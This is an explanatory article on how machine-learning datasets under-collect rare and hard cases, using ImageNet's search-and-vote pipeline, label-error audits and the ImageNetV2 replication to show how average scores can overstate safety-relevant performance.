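# Representativeness of machine-learning datasets: why rare cases are under-collected and what this does to safety-critical claims

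## What does it mean for a dataset to be representative?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a program that finds pedestrians in photographs, engineers collect many photographs, pay people to mark the pedestrians, and run an algorithm that adjusts a model (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) until its output agrees with the marks. How well the program works depends heavily on which photographs they used. If nearly all of them show people walking upright in daylight, the program may miss someone pushing a bicycle at night. If the engineers also test the program on similar photographs, they won't discover the problem until the program is in use on the road.

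Datasets tend to have too few unusual cases, if only because these cases don't turn up often. This does little harm in a program that sorts holiday pictures, but a system used in a car or hospital can injure people if it fails in an unusual case. The argument that such a system is safe usually relies on its results on some dataset, so it matters whether that dataset is representative. "Representative" has several meanings, though people tend to use it as if it had only one, and two of the most useful meanings call for different datasets.

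### Training sets, test sets and the world outside

Engineers normally split a dataset before they start. They fit the model to one part, the training set, and hold back another, the test set, to measure how well the model does on examples it wasn't trained on. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a third part, the validation set, which engineers use to compare versions of a model so that they can save the test set for the end. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases that the model gets right. A benchmark is a fixed test set that many groups use to compare their models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces the rules to letting engineers do anything they like with the training set and then ranking the models on the test set.

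Benchmarks have worked well for picking the better of two models. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, models that rank high on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, also rank high on other image datasets, even one that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Rankings are less consistent for language models, which perform many kinds of tasks. But accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar. This is a problem for safety claims, which are usually about the figure rather than the ranking. Someone deciding whether to allow a self-driving car on public roads learns little from hearing that it misses fewer pedestrians than last year's model, because they need to know how often it misses one.

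The relevant figure is the one for the target population, which is all the cases a system will encounter in use, at the frequencies with which they will occur. Any difference between those cases and the ones in the training or test set is a distribution shift. Stanford AI Lab researchers built the WILDS benchmark from real shifts, including new cameras, other hospitals, other countries and later years. Suresh and Guttag point out that data representing Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that data from Boston thirty years ago may not represent Boston today.

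Testing a model on a random split of one dataset cannot reveal this kind of shift, because the training and test sets have the same gaps. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, warn that when researchers call a model "generalizable", they often mean only that it performs well on held-out examples from the same source. Chasalow and Levy also quote the statistician David Hand, who called the assumption that future cases resemble the original data "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

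For an automated vehicle, engineers limit the target population by setting an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend the vehicle to work. If a robotaxi's domain excludes snow, snow is not a rare case for it, provided the taxi stays off the road when it snows. But the domain does not specify how often situations occur within it. Two cities can both have dry urban roads with low speed limits and still differ greatly in how many cyclists ride against traffic.

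### What people have meant by the word

In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the founder of Norway's statistical office, told a meeting of the International Statistical Institute that one could learn about a country without counting everybody in it. Brewer, in *The First Controversy*, recounts that Kiaer called this the "representative method" and wanted the sample to reflect the whole population in miniature. The idea was poorly received, and one critic thought it dangerous. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, points out that Kiaer held two ideas of a good sample, that it should come from an impartial procedure and that it should look like the population. A fair lottery meets the first condition but can still produce a sample that doesn't look like the population.

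In 1934 Jerzy Neyman argued that representativeness is a property of the sampling method. He called a method representative if it lets the statistician state an error margin that holds at a known rate whatever the population is like. Two years later, a poll by an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, showed that a large sample does not make up for an unsound method. The magazine polled more than 10 million people about the presidential election, got 2.4 million replies, and forecast that Landon would beat Roosevelt by 57% to 43%. Roosevelt won with 62%. Scholars still disagree on whether the error arose because the mailing lists favoured the rich or because the people who replied differed from those who did not.

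Outside statistics, people used "representative" more loosely. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Helen and Robert Lynd wanted to study a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents and left the Black residents out of the results. Their idea of a representative city was closer to an ideal American town than to an average one. George Gallup promoted opinion polls to the public by merging the statistical sense of the word with the political one, presenting a poll as a small electorate. Chasalow and Levy object that calling data representative gives it authority whether or not that authority has been earned.

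In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted the uses of "representative" they could find into six meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, added two from AI papers, which they named "copycat" and "no notion". They then read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two leading 2021 conferences, NeurIPS (machine learning) and ICCV (computer vision), and recorded every use in each, so one paper can count under several meanings.

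| Use of "representative" | What the writer asserts | NeurIPS (108 papers) | ICCV (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General acclaim | The data are good; no reason follows | 10 | 2 |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing in the collecting favoured some cases over others | 41 | 7 |
| Miniature | Each kind of case has the same share in the dataset as in the population | 15 | 10 |
| Typical case | Each example stands for its group, as an average or ideal specimen | 14 | 4 |
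| Coverage | Every relevant kind of case appears, in whatever proportion | 66 | 27 |
| Specified sampling method | The word is a placeholder for a procedure that the writer describes | 108 | 30 |
| Copycat | Artificial examples imitate the real ones | 18 | 5 |
| No notion | Nothing about what the data stand for, or fail to | 2 | 1 |

Writers who mentioned selective forces mostly did so to admit that some were present. Outright acclaim was uncommon, though one team described questions drawn from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". The most common claim about the data themselves was coverage, often expressed by calling the images diverse. Without a list of the kinds of case the dataset should include, such a claim is hard to tell from acclaim. The typical-case sense is the least useful to anyone worried about rare failures, because a collection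 of typical cases deliberately leaves out atypical ones.

In *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022) propose a test for health research in which a study is representative if its estimate holds for the target population. Whether a dataset is representative therefore depends on the question it is used to answer. A dataset may be adequate for estimating how often a detector fails overall but useless for checking whether it detects wheelchairs. To be checkable, a claim of representativeness has to specify the population and the respect in which the dataset represents it, such as "the same share of night scenes as the taxi's actual trips" or "at least 500 images of each type of vehicle".

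### Miniature against coverage

Suppose a team has the budget to label 1,000 street scenes, and a wheelchair user appears in one scene in a thousand. A dataset that is a miniature of the street, with the same proportions, will contain about one wheelchair user. The team needs many more than that to test whether its detector recognizes wheelchair users. With the same budget, it can only get them by making wheelchair users more common in the dataset than they are on the street, which means the dataset is no longer a miniature.

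Suresh and Guttag note that even when a sample matches the population exactly, a model is likely to be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of that population. Chasalow and Levy find that people use "representation bias" for two opposite complaints: that a group's share of the data is wrong, and that its share is right but too small to learn from.

A miniature supports claims about overall frequency, for example that the system errs in 1.5% of uses. Some safety claims are of this type, including the claim that automated cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers. Coverage supports claims about particular kinds of case, for example that the detector finds at least 95% of wheelchair users, 95% of cyclists and 95% of children. It gives an overall rate only if we also know how common each kind is in use. Neither design supports claims about a kind of case that nobody thought to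 include.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the trade-off for training data. They drew two training samples of 31,306 people each from US census records of 195,665 working people in California. One was a miniature, with the state's own proportions of age, sex and race. The other was a coverage sample, which favoured people with unusual records, meaning those with few close neighbours in the data. They used each sample to fit a simple statistical model that predicts income from age, education, working hours and six other facts. Tested on other Californians, the model from the coverage sample had an error about 5% higher. Tested on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, it beat the miniature in 41 of the 50 places, by 4% on average. It also narrowed the disparities they measured between White residents and Native Americans, who make up 0.9% of the Californian records. Predicting income is very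 different from detecting pedestrians, and they warn that sampling for variety does nothing for a group whose recorded features resemble everyone else's. Still, it makes sense that a miniature works best when the model is used on people like those sampled, and that coverage offers some protection when it is used on a different population.

A dataset that matches one population well does not guarantee that a model will perform well in another. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, goes further and argues that even a perfect match provides no information about performance elsewhere. That is a little too strong, because model rankings carry over well from one population to another.

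Survey statisticians have long resolved this conflict by sampling a small group at, say, twenty times the usual rate, provided they know the rate and correct for it afterwards. The sample then has enough of the small group and still yields a sound overall figure. Dataset builders can seldom do this, because nobody knows the odds that a given photograph ended up on the web and then in the dataset. Language-model benchmarks have a similar problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that 17.1% used random sampling from a defined set of tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data, and a further 27.0% did so in part. One example is a benchmark made from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is little evidence of how it handles harder ones.

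### Rare, hard and absent cases

A rare case belongs to a kind that makes up a small share of the target population. A pedestrian in a full Halloween costume is rare, but drivers recognise one immediately. A hard case is one that people or models often get wrong or take longer to recognise, however common it is. A pedestrian mostly hidden behind a parked van is hard to recognise, but common on shopping streets. An absent case belongs to a kind with no examples in the dataset. Street photographs from 2010, for example, contain no rental e-scooters because they weren't yet in use.

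The difference between rare and hard objects matters because they need different remedies. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo studied detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner, in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022). They argue that a model is unsure about rare objects because it has had too few examples, so more examples will help. It is unsure about hard objects because the scene is ambiguous. If only a handful of laser points come back from a distant car, training on more distant cars will not add the missing information. In one of their methods, they took the objects on which several detectors disagreed and discarded any that were 50 metres or more away or had returned 200 points or fewer. The remaining objects included a much higher proportion of rare ones. Their definition of "hard" is narrower than the ordinary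 one, which also covers a picture that takes a person two seconds to make out instead of a fraction of a second. A model may well get better at such pictures with more training examples.

The long tail is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what a system encounters. If a car can encounter 200 sorts of odd object, each in one scene out of 2,000 and never two together, then one scene in ten contains an odd object. Jiang and colleagues stress that much of the tail lies inside ordinary categories. "Vehicle" includes oddly shaped vehicles and "pedestrian" includes people in costume, so counting the examples under each label will not show which rare cases are missing.

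### How an average hides a failure

Take a system that is right on 99% of common cases and on 50% of one rare kind, which makes up 1% of use. Its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.9851,

or about 98.5%. Had it handled the rare kind as well as everything else, the figure would have been 99%. A system that is no better than a coin toss on some kind of case thus loses half a percentage point, and one that failed on that kind every single time would still score 98%.

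If a model is used on 9,900 common cases and 100 rare ones, and makes 99 errors on the common cases and 50 on the rare ones, then the rare cases are 1% of the total but account for about a third of the errors. If the rare cases involve a child running into the road, those 50 errors may also be the most serious, but accuracy counts all errors equally.

The arithmetic also affects what engineers choose to work on. Raising accuracy on common cases from 99% to 99.5% improves the overall score by almost exactly as much as raising accuracy on the rare kind from 50% to 99%. A team competing on a benchmark has no reason to prefer the second improvement, and common cases are easier to collect. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and Greer (2022) criticize benchmarks in general for weighting every item equally, which emphasizes the common cases.

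On a coverage test set, with half common cases and half rare ones, the same system scores 74.5%. A safety engineer wants the separate scores, 99% on common cases and 50% on rare ones, rather than this average, which doesn't reflect accuracy in real use. If rare cases make up 1% of use, weighting the two scores accordingly gives an overall accuracy of 98.5%. The 1% has to come from another source, such as a miniature or a log of real use.

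The pattern also appears in Waymo's detectors. Jiang and colleagues compared a detector trained entirely on human labels with a cheaper one that got many of its training labels from another model. The two did equally well on common vehicles. On rare ones, such as very large vehicles, the detector trained on human labels scored 60.2 out of 100 on a standard detection measure, while the cheaper one scored 43.6.

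They could see the gap because they knew which vehicles to set apart. When nobody has labelled a subgroup, a good average can hide poor performance on it, a problem called hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets within a single label. Breaking results down by the categories in the records is worth doing, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) cautions that failures do not always follow those categories.

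## How do rare and hard cases drop out while a dataset is built?

People who build datasets make reasonable choices about what to look for, where to look and which examples to trust. Each choice tends to exclude a larger share of unusual cases than of ordinary ones, so unusual cases can go missing without anybody deciding to leave them out.

ImageNet is the best example of this, because its creators described their method in detail and other researchers have since rechecked much of the result. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to illustrate most of the nouns in a large English database with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the dataset had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean a smaller part of it, the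 1,000 categories of an annual competition, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

### Choosing the categories

ImageNet took its list of categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into about 80,000 groups of synonyms. Using a ready-made list saved a lot of work, but it also fixed the vocabulary. WordNet dates from the last century and has no entry for anything invented after its editors finished. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), a team that included two of ImageNet's creators, call its vocabulary "stagnant" in *Towards Fairer Datasets*.

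Dataset categories named by a single noun are coarse. The category "ambulance", for example, has no subdivision for an ambulance lying on its side or one in a foreign country's colours. Nobody searches for these versions separately, so nobody notices if they are missing.

The competition's organisers narrowed the list further by picking ImageNet categories at random and then removing by hand any that seemed too obscure. Later they dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach", because an annotator can't easily draw a box around a beach, and replaced 90 others with dog breeds. The final list has 120 breeds of dog and three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. The dataset covers only the categories on this list. Each has 50 validation images, however common or rare the thing is in the world, so their proportions don't match those of any real population.

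### Searching the web

For each ImageNet category, the team sent WordNet's synonyms to several search engines, listed on a 2009 ImageNet poster as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results, so the team also ran queries with the parent category's name added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category.

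An object was among those candidates only if it appeared in a photograph, the photographer uploaded the picture, nearby text named the object, and a search engine ranked the picture near the top. Unusual cases can fail at any of these points. People are seldom taking a photograph when a child runs out from between parked cars, and an insurer that holds such a picture will not post it on Flickr. If somebody uploads a picture of a street party with a wheelchair user in the background, the caption will probably mention the party and not the wheelchair, so a search for wheelchairs won't find it.

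Deng and colleagues report that about 20% of their categories ended up with very few images. Some, such as "vespertilian bat", hardly appeared on the web, and others, such as "two-year-old horse", are difficult to show in a picture.

A less obvious loss comes from how search engines rank images. Yang and colleagues point out that search engines favour the most distinctive pictures of a thing, so ImageNet's beekeepers are mostly people with bees, and its mothers are mostly women holding children. A search for "beekeeper" would rarely return a picture of a beekeeper buying groceries, and, as they concede, an annotator could hardly have confirmed that the person was a beekeeper. They also cite two earlier studies which found that most of the ImageNet competition's images come from Europe and the United States.

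### Putting the candidates to a vote

Image search results were only about 10% accurate, so the ImageNet team hired people to check them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a category's definition, a link to its Wikipedia page and a grid of candidate images. ImageNet slides give the instruction as "Click on the good images." The team wanted variety, so it asked workers to accept objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, but that request can't help a worker who doesn't recognise the object.

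An image was added to ImageNet if it won a "convincing majority" of votes, and the size of that majority depended on the category. At least 10 workers voted on each image in an initial sample, and the team used their votes to estimate how reliable a given result was. Two yes votes with no dissent meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. In some categories, no image won a majority. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) later introduced the term "selection frequency" for the share of annotators who agree that an image shows the object named by its label.

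A separate group of people checked images from 80 of ImageNet's finished categories and judged 99.7% of them correct. This figure is the dataset's precision, the share of accepted images that belong there. It doesn't count the correct images that the workers rejected, and there may have been many. If 10% of the 10,000 candidates per category were correct, each category had about 1,000 correct images, but ImageNet kept a little over 600. Both counts are rough averages, and the 10% comes from an earlier project, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

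### The filter in numbers

A simplified rule makes the effect of the vote easier to see. Suppose ten annotators look at each image and the builders keep it if at least seven accept it. If a share p of people recognise the object, and the annotators judge independently, the chance of keeping the image is the chance of seven or more successes in ten tries:

P(keep) = sum over k = 7, 8, 9, 10 of C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

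where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators say yes.

| Share of people who recognise the object | Chance that the image survives |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 87.9% |
| 70% | 65.0% |
| 60% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 17.2% |
| 40% | 5.5% |

An image that most people can identify, but not easily, is therefore more likely to be dropped than kept. Suppose 90% of the images in a pool are easy (95% of people recognise them) and 10% are hard (60% do). The vote keeps 99.9% of the easy images and 38.2% of the hard ones, or 89.9% and 3.8% of the pool. The share of hard images falls from 10% in the pool to about 4% in the dataset (0.038 / (0.038 + 0.899)), even though every image in the pool had the right label.

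ImageNet's actual filter was less consistent than a strict seven-in-ten rule. When Recht and colleagues had at least ten workers vote again on a sample of the original validation images, the average selection frequency was 71%, so many of those images would have failed such a rule. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, screened their workers, showed each image to 40 of them, and got an average of 85.2%. An image's apparent difficulty therefore depends partly on which workers judge it and how carefully they do so.

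The annotators' vote removes hard images whether or not they are rare. Annotators would easily accept an image of a pedestrian in costume if the search had found one, but they may well reject an image of a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a van. Some images that are hard for a model still get through, since models make mistakes even on images that nearly all annotators accept.

A case that is both rare and hard loses images at every step, and the losses multiply, so the total loss can be large even when no single step looks drastic. Suppose a type of case makes up 1% of the cases a system will meet, people photograph it a third as often as ordinary cases, captions name it half as often, and 38% of its images survive the vote. Its share of the dataset is then about 0.01 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 0.38, or 0.06%, which is roughly one image in 1,600.

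### Rebuilding ImageNet without the annotators

That arithmetic assumes that people's reactions to each image decided whether it was included. Shirali and Hardt (2024) checked this in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* by building a similar dataset from captions alone. They searched for ImageNet's categories in the text of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with their accompanying text.

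An image's caption had to contain one of the category's names, and 21 million captions did. The caption also had to be close in meaning to WordNet's name and definition for the category, because "puma" on the web often refers to a brand rather than the cat. The researchers measured this closeness with CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents similar texts and images as similar lists of numbers. They then discarded images that matched several categories, images that LAION had tagged as unsafe for work, and images that showed the category's name as written text. The resulting collection, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 categories.

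The images in LAIONet were more varied than ImageNet's. Shirali and Hardt used CLIP to compare images within each category, and in almost two-thirds of categories the LAIONet images were significantly less alike. When they selected the captions with a different language model, the figure rose above 70%. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet, and did worse in the categories where LAIONet's images were more varied.

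CLIP's accuracy at naming the objects differed by only 2 points between the two collections, which suggests that the extra variety wasn't just images that didn't show the object. This evidence is limited, though, because CLIP had also helped to choose the images.

Shirali and Hardt explain the difference by how each image was chosen. In LAIONet, selection depended only on the caption. A caption such as "our whippet Daisy" contains very little information about the dog's pose, the light or the background, so choosing by caption can't favour some poses over others by much. In ImageNet, people looked at the whole picture before deciding. Anything in it that made the object easier or harder to recognise could affect their decision, so the selected images were more alike.

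They tested in three ways whether the images themselves, and not only the accompanying text, affected which images entered ImageNet. First, they compared LAIONet with ImageNetV2, a later replica of ImageNet's validation set. Of ImageNetV2's three versions, the one with the lowest selection frequency was the most like LAIONet, and the stricter versions were more like ImageNet. Second, they examined the original Flickr captions, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's training images. Some captions matched their category so poorly that, on average, 200 or more other WordNet categories matched better, so those images are unlikely to have been selected on text alone. Third, they searched LAION for captions that closely resembled the recovered ones. If text alone had determined selection, the two sets of images should have been about equally varied, but the LAION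 images were significantly more varied in almost 70% of categories.

There is good evidence that the image itself influenced selection, but it doesn't show how much of that influence came from the annotators. The search engines may also have used visual features to rank their results, and Shirali and Hardt say they can't identify the exact mechanism. LAION isn't a neutral sample of the web either, because its makers used CLIP to remove pairs whose image and text didn't match well. The recovered captions may be incomplete, and many had no close match in LAION.

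One recommendation for building a diverse dataset is to select images by a short text rather than by the images themselves. This would help with hard cases, but not with rare cases that captions leave out, such as a wheelchair user at a street party.

### What the annotators were never asked

The vote rejected some correct images and accepted some wrong ones. ImageNet's workers saw one proposed label at a time and had to say whether it fitted, without knowing what the other categories were. Most people can't tell the competition's 24 terrier breeds apart, so a worker who sees a terrier under the heading "Norfolk terrier" will probably click on it, even if it is another breed.

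*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of having annotators check each label separately, as the original ImageNet team had done. The study took 10,000 validation images, ten from each category, and added other plausible labels from the predictions of ten models, giving about 14 labels per image in all. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators who checked the labels separately accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. A new group, who saw the likely labels side by side and had to pick one for each object, settled on far fewer labels.

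The vote was therefore much better at removing unrelated objects, such as a teapot among the terriers, than at removing the wrong breed of terrier. When categories were that similar, the label in effect came from the search engine. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the automatic search may have shaped ImageNet's categories more than the human check did. They note that repeating a vote on images that have already passed one tends to underestimate support for the official label, which could inflate the 40% somewhat, but their results held when they varied the number of annotators.

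The same study also found that more than a fifth of the images contain objects from several ImageNet categories. In nearly a third of these, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the official label. For example, a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, tends to appear together with a military uniform. In these images with several objects, models still gave the official label much more often than expected by chance. The models had probably learned which of two objects ImageNet tends to label, which doesn't help them outside ImageNet.

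### The animals in ImageNet

Labelling mistakes matter more for rare things, because a rare thing often has a common look-alike. Wild animals are a good test, since an expert can identify the species in a picture. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, recruited 20 specialists to check the 13,450 validation images in all 269 wild-animal categories of the ImageNet competition. The specialists judged 12.3% of the images mislabelled, even though an image counted as correct when their votes tied. Error rates ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles.

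The black-footed ferret is an endangered, nocturnal animal that few people have photographed. ImageNet has a category for it, but only two of the category's 50 validation images show one. Almost all the others show pet ferrets indoors. Anyone reading the category list would think ImageNet covered the species, yet a model could score 96% on this category by recognising pet ferrets and missing both black-footed ferrets. Similarly, 90% of the images labelled as the European goldfinch are mislabelled, and most of those show the American goldfinch.

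The specialists also found that they couldn't be certain which animals belonged in 11.5% of the categories, and that 11.9% of the categories overlapped with another. For instance, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate categories, although a meerkat is a mongoose.

Even the correctly labelled images over-represent certain places. Of the 25 categories that name a single bird species, 60% are for birds found in the United States, which has 8.4% of the world's bird species, and 48% are for birds found in Europe, which has 5.0% (some live in both). Of about sixty eagle species, only the bald eagle has its own category. Every image labelled "jay" shows a jay, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 species. Context is skewed too. In five of the fish categories, 61.6% of the images include people, often someone holding up a catch.

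In the original quality checks, Russakovsky and colleagues examined 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, or 0.3%. Yet the wildlife errors alone affect about 1,650 of the 50,000 validation images, or 3.3%, before counting any mistakes in the other 731 categories. The two checks used different images from the same pool, and chance can't explain a tenfold gap. The most likely reason is that a person who can't tell a wild ferret from a pet one won't notice the mistake when checking someone else's work.

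### Why not loosen the filter?

ImageNet's creators had good reason to reject most candidate images, since nine in ten were not what the search had asked for. When Recht and colleagues repeated the process years later, they also found that many Flickr results had little or nothing to do with the query. Engstrom and colleagues describe images with a low selection frequency as likely to be confusing or mislabeled. Deng and colleagues also found that the same simple recognition method did better with the cleaned images than with the raw candidates.

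The earlier arithmetic can also show the drawback of a looser rule. Suppose that of 10,000 candidate images, 900 are correct and easy, 100 are correct and hard, and 9,000 are wrong. Suppose also that 450 of the wrong images are look-alikes, each of which 40% of annotators would accept, and that annotators easily reject the rest.

| Votes needed | Easy images kept (of 900) | Hard images kept (of 100) | Look-alikes let in (of 450) | Share of the dataset with a wrong label |
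|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 899 | 38 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 900 | 83 | 165 | 14.4% |

The looser rule keeps 45 more hard images but also lets in 140 more errors, about three for each hard image. The ratio depends on the true number of look-alikes, which nobody knows. Whatever that number is, a vote can't separate a hard image from a wrong one, because people disagree about both. If the errors end up in a test set, a model that correctly says "pet ferret" will be marked wrong.

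Still, many of the images that a strict vote rejects are good. Recht and colleagues report that they could have assembled an even harder test set in which every label was correct and more than half of the workers, on average, had accepted each image. To find such images, builders need a more reliable way to check labels than a crowd's first impression. Luccioni and Rolnick had biologists check those 13,450 images, at a cost of nearly $10,000. A team that records video from a car can often label a half-hidden shape by looking at the next few seconds, when the pedestrian steps out. These methods take more money and effort per image, so ImageNet's creators, who had millions of images to check, relied on a vote.

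Leaving out photographs of objects that people can't recognise does no harm when the aim is to compare models, and it seems unfair to expect a model to recognise them. This argument for filtering doesn't apply to safety, because a car will still encounter dim shapes on the road. A test set without such images measures only how well the system does when the view is good.

### How the gaps spread

Most people who use a benchmark did not help build it and never see the images it left out. When they reuse its images, its categories or the models trained on it, they inherit its gaps.

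Some datasets reuse images from earlier ones. In 2013 the organisers of the ImageNet competition added a task in which a program has to find every object in a scene. They wanted more cluttered pictures and collected some new ones, but their budget was limited, so they took 77% of the task's validation and test images, and 63% of its training images, from the earlier competition. Those images had already been through the search and the vote. Other builders reused parts of the vocabulary, WordNet, and Yang and colleagues list Places, Visual Genome and ShapeNet as examples.

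Gaps in a dataset also affect later projects that reuse models trained on it. Engineers with few images of their own often start from a model already trained on ImageNet and adjust it to their task. Researchers have done this to detect objects, describe pictures and estimate distance from a single photograph. Luccioni and Rolnick point out that people building wildlife-recognition systems do it too, especially if they lack the resources to train a model from scratch. A model that labels pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets is a poor starting point for a survey of endangered species. Further training on good images can correct this, but only if the engineers have such images and know that they need them.

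A popular benchmark is also hard to repair, because any change to its test images or labels breaks the comparison with older models. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) estimates that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several categories, and finds no obvious remedy that would keep old scores comparable. Tsipras and colleagues, among others, have produced corrected labels, but relabelling can't restore images that the builders discarded or never found.

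Newer datasets are far larger and mostly don't use human votes, but they still filter images. LAION kept an image only if CLIP scored it as similar enough to its text, so a model did the filtering that people had done for ImageNet. If CLIP fails to recognise an unusual object, it is likely to give the image a low score, and the image is then removed. The next model trained on the dataset will therefore have fewer examples of the objects that CLIP couldn't recognise.

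## How far do scores fall on less selected images, and do larger models close the gap?

If a dataset leaves out the images that people find hard, models will look better on it than they really are. Since 2019 researchers have checked this by scoring ImageNet-trained models on photographs collected in other ways. Scores fell, in one case by more than 40 points, but the reasons took longer to work out. A score can fall because the model is weak, but also because the new images are harder than their collectors intended, the scoring rule doesn't suit them, or their labels are wrong.

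### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

For years, teams tuned their models against the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This can make models fit the peculiarities of that test set, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues checked for it by following the original collection process to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. If the old scores were sound, models should have scored about as well on the new images.

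They collected a large pool of candidate photographs from Flickr and had workers vote on them, together with a sample of the original images. They then matched the new set to the old one on selection frequency within each of the 1,000 categories. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 60% and 80%, then four of the ten new goldfish images came from that band of the Flickr pool.

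Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test set. Adaptive overfitting was probably not the main reason, because gains on the old test set came with equal or larger gains on the new one. If later models had only adapted to the old images, their lead would have shrunk on the new ones. Difficulty didn't seem to be the reason either, since the average selection frequency was 73% for the new images and 71% for the old ones. Models seemed to do much worse on new photographs even when people found them just as easy.

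### Why the matched images were harder

Engstrom and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. About ten people had voted on each image, which gives only a rough estimate of the share of all annotators who would accept it. The researchers explain the problem with two piles of coins, one in which every coin always lands heads and one in which every coin is fair. After ten flips of each coin, about one fair coin in 1,024 will have landed heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips.

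The Flickr pool contained many images that people often reject, and some of these received high scores by chance. The ImageNet images had already passed an earlier vote, so their high scores were more likely to be accurate. Among images with the same score, those from Flickr were therefore harder on average.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let s be an image's true selection frequency, and let n be the number of annotators who vote on it. Engstrom and colleagues describe the spread of s in the Flickr pool by a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. For ImageNet they use the same curve with α + 1 in place of α, which shifts it towards images that are easier to recognise. The matched set then turns out to be a mixture:

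matched set = n / (n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Flickr pool.

Suppose that α = β = 2, which gives an average selection frequency of 50% in the pool and 60% in ImageNet. With these curves, images of frequency s are 2s times as common in ImageNet as in the pool, so perfect matching would give each Flickr image a weight of 2s. But the builders don't know s. They know only that k of the ten annotators said yes, and among Flickr images with k yes votes the true frequency averages (k + 2)/14. Matching on votes therefore gives the image a weight of 2 × (k + 2)/14. An image of true frequency s gets 10s yes votes on average, so its average weight is

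2 × (10s + 2)/14 = (10/14) × 2s + (4/14) × 1.

The term with 2s reproduces ImageNet, while the other term gives every Flickr image the same weight regardless of difficulty. With ten annotators, the matched set is therefore 10/14 (71%) ImageNet-like images and 4/14 (29%) images drawn uniformly from the Flickr pool. Its average selection frequency is 57.1% instead of the intended 60%.

| Annotators per image | Share like ImageNet | Share like the Flickr pool | Average selection frequency |
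|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| 40 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 59.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

These values of α and β are only an illustration, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on them. Collecting more votes shrinks the bias but doesn't remove it. The builders also can't detect the bias from their own votes, because they chose the images to make those votes match.

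### How much of the drop remained

Engstrom and colleagues needed new votes to detect the bias. In a 40-person vote, the old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. The new images had seemed 2 points easier than the old ones but were about 4.5 points harder.

Because Engstrom and colleagues had screened their workers more strictly, they also looked for the bias in the original votes. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts. They also matched images on five of the votes, checked the result against the remaining votes, and found that the five had overstated the new images' selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

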